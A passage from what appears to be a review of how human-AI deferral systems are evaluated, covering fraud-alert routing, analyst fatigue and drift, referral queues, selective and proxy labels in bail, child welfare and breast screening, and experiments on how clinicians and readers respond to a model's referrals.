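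DeCCaF first trains a classifier to estimate the chance that an application is fraudulent. It then trains a single model of the whole team, which takes the application and an analyst's identity and estimates the chance that this analyst will be right. Sharing one model lets it learn from the whole team's decisions when it has few from any one person. Both models give more weight to cases where an error would cost more. Finally, for each batch, a solver chooses the assignments A that maximise

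Σᵢ Σₐ P(correct | case i, decider a) · Aᵢₐ

Here Aᵢₐ is 1 if decider a gets case i and 0 otherwise. Each case must go to exactly one decider, and each analyst gets a set number of cases. These numbers can change daily without retraining, for example when an analyst is on holiday.

The researchers tested DeCCaF with teams of nine artificial analysts. They combined two alert rates with three ratios between the costs of the two types of error to create six scenarios, each with its own team and 25 variations in past assignments and workload limits. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and the nine analysts and the classifier each decided about a tenth of the alerts. The training data included about 2,900 decisions per analyst.

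The alternatives were random assignment, the classifier alone and an earlier method that trains a separate model for each analyst. The table gives the average weighted number of errors per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud counting as 1.

| Legitimate applications flagged | Wrongful rejections that cost as much as one missed fraud | Classifier alone | Random | Separate models | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
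| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 18 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 18 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

DeCCaF had the lowest average cost in every scenario, about 1% to 19% lower than random assignment's. In the first scenario it beat random assignment in only 14 of the 25 variations, which could easily be chance. In both scenarios with a ratio of 88, its predictions of whether an analyst would be right had an AUC below 0.5, so they ranked cases worse than guessing. It still clearly beat random assignment in one of the two, probably because it chose well which alerts to leave to the classifier.

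The gain over the classifier is weaker evidence, because it follows partly from how Alves and colleagues built the simulated analysts. They drew each analyst's target cost from a distribution centred on the classifier's cost, then capped it at 70% of the cost of rejecting every alert. In the first scenario, the classifier did no better in the test than rejecting every alert. If that was also true in the month used to set the analysts' error rates, the cap set every analyst's target cost at least 30% below the classifier's. Even random assignment, which uses no knowledge of anyone's strengths, beat the classifier in all six scenarios.

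A real fraud team would also have trouble comparing its analysts, because DeCCaF may give the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose error rate would then look worse than a weaker colleague's. The researchers suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow fair comparisons and provide fresh data for retraining.

### People who tire

The artificial analysts in FiFAR and DeCCaF perform as well at the end of the day as at the start, which is often not true of real people. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

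*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* makes a person's accuracy depend on n, the number of cases referred to them so far in the session:

accuracy = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀)(n/n₁)², up to n = n₁

accuracy = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(n − n₂))), after that

The person's performance rises from w₀ to w_peak as they warm up over the first n₁ referrals, then declines towards w_base, fastest around n₂. In a session of 200 cases, one of the paper's example curves starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after 10 referrals, and falls to 85% after 75 and about 72% after 100. The person doesn't tire from cases the model decides, and recovers fully overnight.

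A fixed threshold is no longer the best rule for such a person. If the model has an 80% chance of being right on a case, this person is the better choice only until about the 82nd referral. Each referral after the warm-up also makes the person slightly worse at later ones, so the rule should save their fresh attention for the cases where it helps most. The system learns this rule from many simulated sessions, with a limit on total referrals.

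The researchers tested the system on CIFAR-100 photographs with simulated people whose fatigue patterns differed from those in training. They averaged accuracy over every share of cases the model might handle itself. Compared with the best of four methods that ignore fatigue, the system was more accurate by 2.5 percentage points when people stayed accurate, 4.6 with normal fatigue and 4.2 with rapid fatigue.

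Sharing the cases between model and person improved on using the better of the two for everything when people had normal or rapid fatigue, but not when they stayed accurate. In this simulation a person's chance of error depends only on how many cases they have handled, so nothing can be gained by giving people the photographs they are best at judging. The benefit of sharing therefore came largely from the assumed fatigue.

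### People whose skill drifts

Fatigue is only one reason for accuracy to change. Mou and colleagues let it follow any pattern over time. Their best rule refers case x at time t if

P_t(person is right | x) ≥ P(model is right | x)

Only the left side changes with time. The system estimates it by learning the person's usual pattern during training and tracking whether their recent decisions were right. It can observe this only for referred cases, so if it stops referring cases to someone who is tired, it cannot detect when they recover.

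The first test of the system used CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and simulated people who followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators. The system raised accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points compared with a rule that ignores time.

Most of the gain came from knowing the person's usual pattern, since withholding all feedback about recent decisions lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the person departed from that pattern, adding up to 0.58 points for one annotator whose own accuracy temporarily dropped by 15 points. An organisation whose staff tire predictably might therefore get most of the benefit from thresholds that vary with the time of day.

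A second test, on chest X-rays, simulated a radiologist whose performance declined with fatigue over the working week. The system's average AUC was 0.836, compared with 0.792 for the rule that ignored time. Mou and colleagues took the shape of the decline from a study of trainee radiologists but amplified it to make the differences between methods easier to see, so a hospital should expect a smaller gain.

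### Referrals that wait in a queue

In the fatigue and drift models, a referred case gets an immediate decision. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* assumes instead that the person is always right but may be busy. If b cases are waiting, the number waiting in the next round is

max(0, b + a − c)

where a is 1 if the system refers the current case and 0 if it does not, and c is the number of cases that people can finish in the round. Every waiting case adds a holding cost in each round, every referral has a review cost, and every wrong answer from the model has an error cost.

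The best rule refers a case if the model's chance of being right is below

1 − (marginal cost of a referral) / (cost of an error)

The marginal cost of a referral includes the review and the extra waiting it causes. For example, suppose an error costs 100, a review costs 10, each round of waiting costs 2 per case, and people have a 50% chance of finishing one case in each round. For the last case of the day, the marginal cost is 12 + 4b, where b is the number of cases already waiting. If no cases are waiting, the system should refer the case when the model has less than an 88% chance of being right. If ten are waiting, the threshold falls to 48%. Earlier in the day, a referral can also delay cases that have yet to arrive, which tends to lower the threshold further.

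The model's accuracy at each confidence level is unknown at the start, and the system can estimate it only from referred cases. If a few unrepresentative early results made the model look reliable at some level, the system might stop referring cases at that level and never collect the data needed to correct the error. The paper's algorithm therefore uses a cautious estimate of the model's accuracy, so it refers more cases until it has enough evidence.

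In a test on 50,000 medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when the simulated experts could finish each referred case before the next question arrived. When they were slower, ignoring the queue led to much higher costs. Because the simulated experts never make mistakes, the test cannot show what happens when a long queue makes people hurry.

### Checking the artificial people

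Mou and colleagues also compared their simulation with real decisions. They replayed the 200 answers each of the three annotators had given, in the original order, and recalculated the gain over the rule that ignores time.

| Annotator | Gain with artificial answers | Gain with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| 454 | 3.3 points | 3.8 points |
| 1004 | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |
| 54 | 0.9 points | 0.8 points |

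The agreement is close, but there were so few answers that the 95% interval for the first annotator's real gain runs from 1.7 to 6.0 points, and the third annotator's gain could be due to chance. At any given time, the artificial annotators were equally likely to be wrong on every photograph, whereas real people find some photographs harder. This simplification seems to have caused little error here. But the accuracy curves came from the same answers that Mou and colleagues replayed, so the comparison cannot show whether an annotator would follow the same curve on another day.

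The fatigue researchers ran a weaker check. They took a published curve in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, and applied the same decline to a simulated person classifying images of colon tissue. Their system still beat the alternatives. The published curve supports the assumed size of the decline, but the test included no decisions by real people about the tissue images.

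Other simulations also model how people respond to advice. *HCCD-DS v2* (Kesgin, 2026) presents an artificial dataset in which users with different levels of expertise accept or override a model's recommendations in healthcare, cybersecurity and networks of connected devices. The researcher sets how readily these users override the model, rather than measuring it in an experiment.

An organisation can still learn from artificial decision-makers before it has records of its own staff. It can vary one assumption at a time, such as how closely people follow the model's score or how quickly they tire, and see when the best routing rule changes. The exact value of an assumption matters little to the choice of rule if the same rule is best throughout the plausible range. If the best rule changes, as it did between FiFAR's standard and model-agreeing analysts, that behaviour is the one to measure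 first. Alves and colleagues say that training a system for actual use would require real experts' decisions, and that researchers should prefer real decisions wherever they exist.

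## When the labels are missing or measure the wrong thing

Recorded decisions, unlike artificial ones, can determine which cases have labels. In bail, lending, hiring and parts of medicine, the outcomes we can observe depend on what people decided earlier. This is a problem because the cases with no observed outcome are often the ones a new rule would decide differently.

### Defendants whom judges detained

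After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial or must wait in jail. Court records later show whether a released defendant came back for the hearing, but nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have. Researchers call these outcomes selective labels, because an earlier human decision determined which cases have a label. Similarly, a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

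Suppose judges handled 1,000 defendants and released 700, of whom 105 (15%) failed to return to court. An analyst wants to simulate a rule that releases the 700 defendants with the lowest risk scores. The judges had released 600 of these 700, and 60 of those 600 failed to return. The outcomes for the other 100 are missing because the judges had detained them.

If all 100 would have returned, the rule has 60 failures among 700 releases, a rate of 8.6%. If none would have, it has 160 failures, or 22.9%. The judges' failure rate of 15% falls inside this range, so we cannot tell from the records alone whether the rule is better or worse than the judges.

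The rule would detain 100 defendants whom the judges released, 45 of whom failed to return, and release 100 whom the judges detained. The rule is better if fewer than 45 of the second group would have failed to return if released.

The range is 14.3 percentage points wide, which is the 100 unlabelled releases divided by all 700. An analyst can therefore work out how much the missing labels matter before making any assumption about them. A stricter rule that released only the 600 labelled defendants would have a failure rate of exactly 10%. An analyst can fully test a rule from the records if it releases only some of the people the judges released.

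Dropping the unlabelled cases hides the problem. The analyst would report 60 failures in 600 releases, or 10%, as the rule's result, and so would assume that the people judges detained are no riskier than those they released. In hospital data, analysts sometimes count untested patients as healthy instead, which can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose two groups each include 100 people with a disease, and doctors test 80 of them in one group and 50 in the other. A model that flags every sick person would appear to raise 20 false alarms in the first group and 50 in the second.

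### What lenient judges reveal

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on the released defendants and simulated a rule that releases people from lowest to highest predicted risk until it reaches a chosen release rate. New York law directed judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not appear in court, so "crime" in the main results means failing to appear.

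At the judges' jailing rate, the simulated rule reduced crime by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, it could reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The judges had released about 74% of defendants, so that full reduction would raise the release rate to about 85%.

The rule would release many people whom the judges had detained, so the researchers had to estimate their outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. The estimate would be too favourable if judges had detained people for good reasons that do not appear in the data.

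Differences between judges offer a way to check. *Simple rules for complex decisions*, a 2017 paper that simulates another bail system, reports that some judges released just 50% of defendants and others more than 90%. If each judge sees a similar mix of cases, the lenient judges have released many people like those whom strict judges detain, and the records include the outcomes for those released.

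Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, turned this into a method called contraction. It works as follows, with invented numbers:

1. Find the most lenient judge. Suppose she saw 1,000 defendants and released 900, so only 100 outcomes are missing.
2. Choose the release rate to test, such as 70%.
3. Rank her 900 released defendants by the model's risk score.
4. Remove the 200 with the highest scores, as if the model had detained them. With the 100 whom she detained, this makes 300 detentions.
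5. Count the failures among the remaining 700, all of whom have known outcomes. Suppose there are 84.
6. Compare this with judges who themselves released 70% of similar defendants. If they had 105 failures per 1,000 defendants, the model's choices avoided 21.

This count includes only failures that actually happened, so the analyst never has to guess what a detained person would have done. The method therefore works even if judges use information that is missing from the data. But it requires that judges see comparable cases, which is plausible when a rota assigns the cases. It also can't test a release rate above 90%, the most lenient judge's rate, and one judge's caseload may be too small for a precise estimate.

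Strictly speaking, contraction tests the judge and model together, because the 100 people whom the lenient judge detained stay detained. A model working alone might release some of them. If it released 30, then 30 of its 700 releases would have no label, and its possible failure rates would span 4.3 percentage points, compared with 14.3 in the earlier example.

Kleinberg and colleagues applied the same idea to groups of judges. They started with the defendants whom the most lenient group had released and used the model to choose more of them to detain, until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter group. Crime fell more than it had under the stricter judges. This is better evidence for the model's ranking than the headline figures because it doesn't depend on filled-in outcomes. However, it covers only the range of release rates that judges used.

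Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested contraction on health care and insurance data. In any such field, the analyst has to check how cases reach the decision-makers. If a hospital sends its sickest patients to its most cautious doctors, outcomes for a lenient doctor's patients can't be used to predict outcomes for the cautious doctors' patients. Differences between decision-makers can also help train a model. In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a method for training a classifier, whether these differences determine its error rate exactly or only limit it to a range.

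### Reasons missing from the records

*Simple rules for complex decisions* estimated that one statistical rule could release 84% of defendants, with a failure-to-appear rate of 14%. For nearly every judge, the researchers found a threshold that would release more defendants and reduce missed appearances. Judges' decisions were only weakly related to estimated risk. For example, judges released about half of young defendants who had missed court at least four times, and about half of older defendants who had missed it once, even though the older group was much less risky.

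This could mean that the judges misjudged the risk. Or they might have picked out the more reliable half of the young defendants by something absent from the data, such as a relative who came to court and promised to bring the defendant back. An unrecorded factor that affects both the decision and the outcome is an unmeasured confounder.

In the example of the 700 releases, the simplest assumption is that no such factor exists. The 100 detained people would then fail at the same 10% rate as the 600 released people with similar scores, and the rule's overall failure rate would be 10%. If the judges' extra information was at all useful, the detained people were riskier than that, so the overall rate lies between 10% and 22.9%. Lowering the upper limit requires an assumption about how strong the hidden factor could have been.

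Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, use a standard way of stating that assumption, the marginal sensitivity model:

1/Γ ≤ (odds of the decision, given the record and the outcome) / (odds of the decision, given the record alone) ≤ Γ

With Γ = 1, there is no unmeasured confounding. A larger Γ allows hidden information to have had more influence on the decision.

In the example, suppose the 700 defendants look alike on paper. The judges released 600 and detained 100, so the odds of release given the record were 6 to 1. If Γ is 3, the odds for people who would fail to return could be as low as 2 to 1 or as high as 18 to 1. Sixty of the released defendants failed to return, so odds of 2 to 1 imply that 30 of the detained defendants would have failed to return too, and odds of 18 to 1 imply about three.

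| Γ | Detained people who would have failed | Failure rate of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 5 to 20 | 9.3% to 11.4% |
| 3 | 3 to 30 | 9.0% to 12.9% |
| 4.5 | 2 to 45 | 8.9% to 15.0% |
| No limit | 0 to 100 | 8.6% to 22.9% |

The rule beats the judges' 15% for any Γ below 4.5. To assess whether a value that high is plausible, an analyst can hide a recorded factor, such as previous missed hearings, and measure how much this changes the odds of release. If hiding the most important recorded factor changes the odds twofold, an unrecorded one would have to be far more influential to reverse the result. The analyst must still judge whether such a factor is plausible, because no data can rule it out.

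Gao and Yin give an artificial example of the error a hidden factor can cause. In medical terms, half the patients gain 2 points of health with a treatment and none without it. The other half gain none with the treatment and 1 point without it. The two groups have identical records, but clinicians can tell them apart at the bedside well enough to choose correctly for 80% of each group.

| | Average gain per patient |
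|---|---|
| Clinicians decide | 1.2 |
| Model treats everyone, estimated from treated patients' records | 1.6 |
| Model treats everyone, true result | 1.0 |

The estimate of 1.6 is too high because clinicians had mostly treated the patients who would benefit. An analyst who trusted it would replace the clinicians with a model that does worse.

Gao and Yin's method instead chooses the routing rule and the model's decisions that do best in the worst case that Γ allows. Here the clinicians' decisions correspond to a Γ of 4, and the worst-case gain from treating everyone is 1.0. This is below 1.2, so the method leaves the patients with the clinicians. Gao and Yin prove that such a system improves on both people alone and a chosen baseline policy when its worst-case result beats theirs, but only if Γ is large enough to cover the real confounding. If Γ is too large, the system will send people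 many cases that the model would have decided better.

Cases that the rule refers to a person need no such correction, because the records already show what a person decided and what happened next. Missing outcomes affect only the cases that the model keeps and would decide differently from the recorded decision. The hidden information that makes the model's results hard to estimate is also a reason to keep people involved.

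### Decisions that never vary

When past decision-makers treated similar cases differently, an analyst can reweight the recorded outcomes. If a lender offered a low interest rate to one in five customers of a certain kind, each customer who got the offer counts five times in estimating what would happen if all customers of that kind got it. This method, called inverse propensity weighting, assumes that the records include everything that affected both the offer and the outcome.

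The method fails if the lender never offered those customers the low rate, because there is nobody to reweight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail on selective labels, even if no information is hidden. Contraction has the same limit, because even the most lenient judge may detain everyone accused of certain crimes.

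*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) suggests that when experts always choose the same action for some kind of case, they may know it is right, and the system can learn from their choice. The method also sends people the cases that look unlike anything in the past data. Both precautions are sensible, but neither reveals what the untried action would have achieved.

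### Foster care as a measure of risk

A label can exist for every case and still measure the wrong thing. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) distinguish the outcome that decision-makers care about (Y*) from the recorded outcome that stands in for it (Y), which they call a proxy label. For example, health systems have used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for medical need. Care for Black patients in the United States often costs less than care for white patients with similar needs, so a model that predicts cost can give healthier white patients priority over sicker Black patients.

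Child-welfare screening has several of these problems. Hotline workers receive reports of abuse or neglect and decide which ones a social worker should investigate. They want to know whether the child is at risk, but the models that some agencies use to advise them predict whether the child will later go into foster care (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*). Many children at risk need other help and never leave their families.

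Suppose that 100 of 1,000 calls concern a child at risk, and that 20 of these children will go into foster care. The agency can investigate 100 calls, so the model and the call workers each choose 100.

| | Model's choice | Call workers' choice |
|---|---|---|
| Children who will go into foster care (20) | 18 | 14 |
| Other children at risk (80) | 30 | 56 |
| All children at risk (100) | 48 | 70 |

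The model finds 90% of the cases that are positive under the foster-care label, and the workers find 70%. But the model finds only 48% of the children who are at risk, while the workers find 70%. The results of a simulation using the foster-care label would therefore support giving the model more of the decisions, which would leave more at-risk children without a visit. The model does better on the foster-care label because it was trained to predict that label, while the workers were pursuing a broader aim.

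The visits also affect the label. If a social worker's visit makes a child safer and the family stays together, the agency records an investigation with no placement, which looks like a false alarm. The agency also has labels only for the calls it chose to investigate.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found evidence of the same mismatch in real hotline data. Call workers treated some cases as high-risk that a model trained on foster-care placements did not. To address this, the researchers trained a second model to predict the workers' past decisions, then looked for cases where its prediction was confident and did not depend on the decisions of just one or a few workers. They inferred that the workers agreed on those cases and used the workers' decision as the label. For all other cases, they used the observed outcome. This significantly improved precision on the high-risk cases that the foster-care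 label had missed.

The method assumes that workers who agree are right, but they may share a mistaken belief or a prejudice, and the data cannot show whether they do. The researchers suggest checking whether the agreed decisions burden some groups more than others, but they say this check cannot settle the question either.

Kleinberg and colleagues addressed the proxy problem in bail decisions by testing other outcomes that judges might care about. They found that the rule reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and reported that it could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities. An organisation can run the same test on whatever outcomes it records. The choice of label matters less if a rule does better on all of them. If it does better on one and worse on another, the organisation has to decide which it values more before it can say whether the system has improved.

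### When the people under test supply the labels

For hateful comments or suspicious X-rays, there may be no later event to use as a label, so developers often ask several people to judge each case and take the majority answer. If those people's answers also serve as the human decisions in a simulation, the people have an unfair advantage.

When the label is the annotators' majority answer, a simulation can overrate the annotators relative to the model, because each annotator's own vote helps decide the label. Suppose three annotators and a model each have an 80% chance of being right on every yes-or-no question, with independent errors. Each annotator will agree with the label 84% of the time, but the model will agree with it only 73.8% of the time. The simulation would therefore put the person about ten points ahead and refer too many cases to them. Okati and colleagues' tests on tweets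 and galaxies had labels of this kind.

A label from a separate panel removes this advantage. In the example, both the person and the model would then score 73.8%. Both scores would still be too low, because the panel's majority is sometimes wrong.

A separate panel doesn't help with errors that a whole profession tends to make. A model trained on radiologists' diagnoses can learn their shared mistakes, and other radiologists will mark those mistakes as correct. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* argues that nobody can detect biased labels from observational data alone. If doctors diagnose a disease less often in one group, the disease may be rarer there or the doctors may be missing it. The paper suggests consulting domain experts, comparing the label with other health outcomes, re-examining part of the data in more detail, or running a dedicated experiment.

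### Women whom only the model flagged

Breast screening data has both selective labels and labels that come from the readers being tested. Women whom the readers recall have further tests, which usually settle whether they have cancer, but women whom the readers clear do not. If a model flags a mammogram that both readers considered normal, there are no follow-up tests from the time to show whether the model was right.

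Simulating an arbitration panel supplies a decision to recall such a woman or not, but it cannot supply the result of her tests.

If the label counts only cancers found at screening, flagging a cancer that the readers missed is scored as a false alarm, so the simulation cannot measure how many additional cancers the model would find. Leibig and colleagues' simulation had this limitation.

Follow-up supplies some of the missing labels. Warren and colleagues and Kelly and colleagues, for example, used a 39-month label. If a woman whom only the model flagged is diagnosed with cancer in that time, the model may have detected an early sign of it.

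In an invented group of 10,000 women, the readers find 80 cancers. The model also flags 300 women whom both readers cleared. During follow-up, eight of the 300 develop symptoms and are diagnosed with cancer, and the next screening finds cancer in another 12. If all 300 had gone to an assessment clinic at the start, the clinic might have found anywhere from none to all 20 of these cancers. The detection rate would have been between 8 and 10 per 1,000 women, or a little higher if some of the other 280 women had still-undiagnosed cancers.

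Longer follow-up finds more of the cancers that were present at the first screening, but it also adds cancers that had not yet formed or were too small to see, so it cannot simply replace tests done at the time. Kelly and colleagues' model was much less sensitive when measured against the 39-month label than against only the cancers found at screening. Some of the additional cancers were probably visible but missed, while others could not have been detected by any reader or model.

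Checking where the cancer appeared can reduce the doubt. If the model marked a spot in the left breast and the cancer developed in the right, the flag was probably a coincidence. Radiologists can also look again at the old mammogram, but knowing about the later diagnosis makes a faint sign easier to see. Even if the sign was clearly there, the clinic's tests might not have confirmed a cancer at that stage.

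The absence of a diagnosis is uncertain evidence too, because the next screening can again miss a slow-growing cancer, and some women move away or do not attend. The model might also find cancers that would never have harmed the woman, which would raise the detection rate without improving anyone's health.

The records are much more informative about cancers that the readers found and a model would miss. If the readers recalled a woman whom the model would have cleared, she has had the tests. A simulation of triage can therefore count the screening-found cancers among the women the model clears, just as the bail records can fully test a stricter rule. Its estimate of how many extra cancers the model would find is less certain, because that depends on women who never had the tests.

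A service can narrow this uncertainty by examining some of the women whom only the model flags. Readers did this in an extra review during GEMINI, a Scottish evaluation on live cases. A small sample still leaves a wide range of possible totals. If a clinic tested a random 100 of the 300 women in the example and found five cancers, the best estimate for all 300 would be 15, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 34.

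## Experiments in which people decide the referred cases

Offline simulations assume that people will keep deciding cases as they did before the model was introduced. Researchers can test this assumption by giving people the cases that a new system would send them, as Warren and colleagues did when they brought 22 readers back to arbitrate.

### Fresh arbitration of 8,732 cases

Warren and colleagues compared two versions of double reading on the same 45,602 women, 723 of whom received a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. Both versions used the first reader's recorded decision. For the second opinion, the "human arm" used the second reader's recorded decision and the "AI arm" used the model's. In both arms, the 22 readers then worked in pairs to arbitrate every case for which their centre's rules required arbitration. They saw the current mammogram, any earlier one and the first two opinions,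 including boxes the model had drawn around suspicious areas.

| | Human arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity before arbitration | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Sensitivity after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity before arbitration | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 473 of the women with cancer and the human arm 403. After arbitration, the numbers were 356 and 347. The difference had fallen from 70 women to nine, and a difference of nine could be due to chance.

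The lead had come entirely from cancers that the original screening did not find and that later caused symptoms or appeared at the next round. The AI arm flagged 124 of these women, and the panels recalled 31 (25%) of them. The human arm flagged 51, and the panels recalled 21 (41%). A simulation that applied the human arm's recall rate to the AI arm's flags would have predicted about 20 more recalls of women with these cancers than the panels made.

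In total, the panels overruled the model on 93 women whom it had correctly flagged. Expert annotations show where the cancer was in 84 of these cases. The model had marked a correct place in 48 of the 84. In the other 36 it had marked only wrong places, so a recall might not have found the cancer. The readers could also consult earlier mammograms, where these existed, which the model did not use. Three quarters of the 93 women had one, compared with half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. A suspicious spot that had not changed in three years may have looked harmless to them.

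The same scepticism also led the panels to correctly reject 2,307 of the model's 3,124 false alarms, about 25 for every cancer on which they wrongly overruled the model.

The human arm can also be compared with the original records. The original screening found 352 of the cancers, so it must have recalled all of those women. Given the same two human opinions, the new panels recalled only 326 of them, but also recalled 21 women whose cancers were found later, for a total of 347. Recorded decisions can thus predict the total quite well but individual decisions poorly.

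This difference does not show that the new panels were worse, because the label for cancers found at screening comes from the original decisions and so favours those decisions. Having new panels arbitrate both arms avoids giving the human arm this advantage.

### Why one centre needed so many more arbitrations

With the model as second reader, arbitrations rose by 142% at the first centre (from 891 to 2,158) and by 22% at the second (from 2,558 to 3,125). The first centre arbitrates only disagreements, whereas the second arbitrates every recall.

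Suppose two human readers each recall 40 women from a group of 1,000, including 30 whom both recall. A model that replaces the second reader recalls 60, including 20 of the first reader's 40.

| Cases that go to arbitration | Two human readers | First reader and model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements only | 20 | 60 | 200% |
| Every recall | 50 | 80 | 60% |

A service that arbitrates only disagreements starts with fewer arbitrations, because women whom both readers recall go straight to the clinic. It also gains an arbitration whenever the model clears a woman whom both human readers would have recalled, whereas the other service would have arbitrated her case anyway.

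The readers' habits added to the gap between the two London centres. Human readers flagged more freely at the second centre, but the model's flagging varied less between the two, so replacing a human reader with the model added more flags at the first.

The time savings at the two centres were closer than these percentages suggest. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, the published counts imply a saving of about a third at both centres, but Warren and colleagues report savings of 36% and 44% on the same assumption.

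### Second readers who see a first reading by AI

Warren and colleagues' panels always knew which opinion came from the model. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, hid the source of the first opinion in half of their cases. They used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of them with cancer. Either an AI system or one of five radiologists read each mammogram first and marked suspicious areas. Four other radiologists then read all 220 and could accept, reject or add marks. The researchers randomised whether each second reader got the AI's marks or a radiologist's, and whether the source was revealed.

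| First reader | Sensitivity, first reading | Sensitivity, final decision | Specificity, first reading | Specificity, final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 83.6% | 85.2% | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 90.7% | 84.5% | 83.6% |

The second readers removed many of the AI's false alarms, but not enough to make up for its lower specificity. They also found fewer additional cancers when the AI was the first reader than when a radiologist was.

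Adjusted for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one. Sossavi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the second readers scrutinised the AI more closely. Alternatively, the AI's mistakes may have been easier to recognise. The second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms about benign macrocalcifications (large calcium deposits), but only 21% of those about benign masses.

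The evidence on revealing the source is clearer, because the researchers randomised whether second readers knew who had made the first reading. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew and in 13.6% when they did not. The mammograms and marks were the same in both conditions, so knowing the source must have changed some decisions.

### When the model says only that it defers

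The assumption that people decide as before looks safer in referral, where they need not see the model's opinion. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, give a way to state what this assumption leaves out:

system loss = triage effect + response effect

An offline simulation computes the triage effect by assuming that people follow every recommendation and decide the referred cases as they did without the system. The response effect is the change in outcomes when people's actual behaviour differs from that assumption. For example, if people made 30 errors on the referred cases in the recorded data and make 36 once the model is in use, the response effect is 6 more errors.

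Records that predate the model cannot show the response effect. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that this effect may also depend on the algorithm's whole recommendation rule, because people may interpret a recommendation to hire someone differently if the algorithm recommends hiring everybody.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, people's response was helpful. The researchers asked 198 people recruited online to look for animals in 80 wildlife photographs that a model had referred, chosen so that the model was right on half of them. Each participant judged 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a message saying that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction and 20 with both.

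The deferral message alone raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%. The researchers suggest that people expected a difficult image and concentrated harder. Showing the model's prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a model's output. On photographs the model got wrong, seeing its prediction without a deferral message lowered accuracy by 8.7 points. On those it got right, the prediction raised accuracy by only 5.1 points, because most people already agreed with it. Referred cases are the ones a model most often gets wrong, so showing its prediction for them is especially risky.

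The rule in this study referred only 1% of images, so a gain of 3.5 points on those images would raise the accuracy of the whole system by 0.035 points.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found a more worrying response among 259 clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once, and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

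Each clinician first decided three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw the model's estimate for every condition. For the other group, the researchers replaced all the wrong estimates, and a few correct ones, with a message saying that the model "defers to you". The table covers only the conditions for which the second group saw this message, or would have seen it.

| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
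|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Model's estimate shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. A simulation using the clinicians' decisions without AI would have predicted 31 missed treatments for every 100 patients who needed treatment, but the actual number was 42.

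When the model showed no estimate for a condition, the clinicians may have assumed that it had found no sign of that condition, although they had to confirm beforehand that a missing estimate did not mean this. Conditions with a displayed estimate may also have come to mind more easily. This could explain the contrast with the wildlife study, where the model had only one prediction to show or withhold. Everyone worked without AI first, and some may have become tired or hasty by the later cases. This weakens the comparison between working with and without AI, but not the comparison between the two AI groups.

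### A different mix of cases

People may do better or worse on referred cases just because those cases are different. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) tried to separate this from the effect of knowing about the model. Their 196 participants identified objects in distorted photographs. A model used past human answers to estimate how confident people would be about each photograph, and it referred a photograph if this estimate was higher than its own confidence. One group of participants received a random selection of photographs. Two other groups received referred photographs, but only one of these groups knew that a model had chosen the photographs.

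Both groups given referred photographs did better than the group given random ones, and the researchers found no difference between the two referred groups. The improvement therefore seems to come from giving people photographs that suit them. A simulation using recorded decisions on the same photographs would already include this improvement. However, with only 196 people in three groups, the researchers could easily have missed a small effect of knowing about the model.

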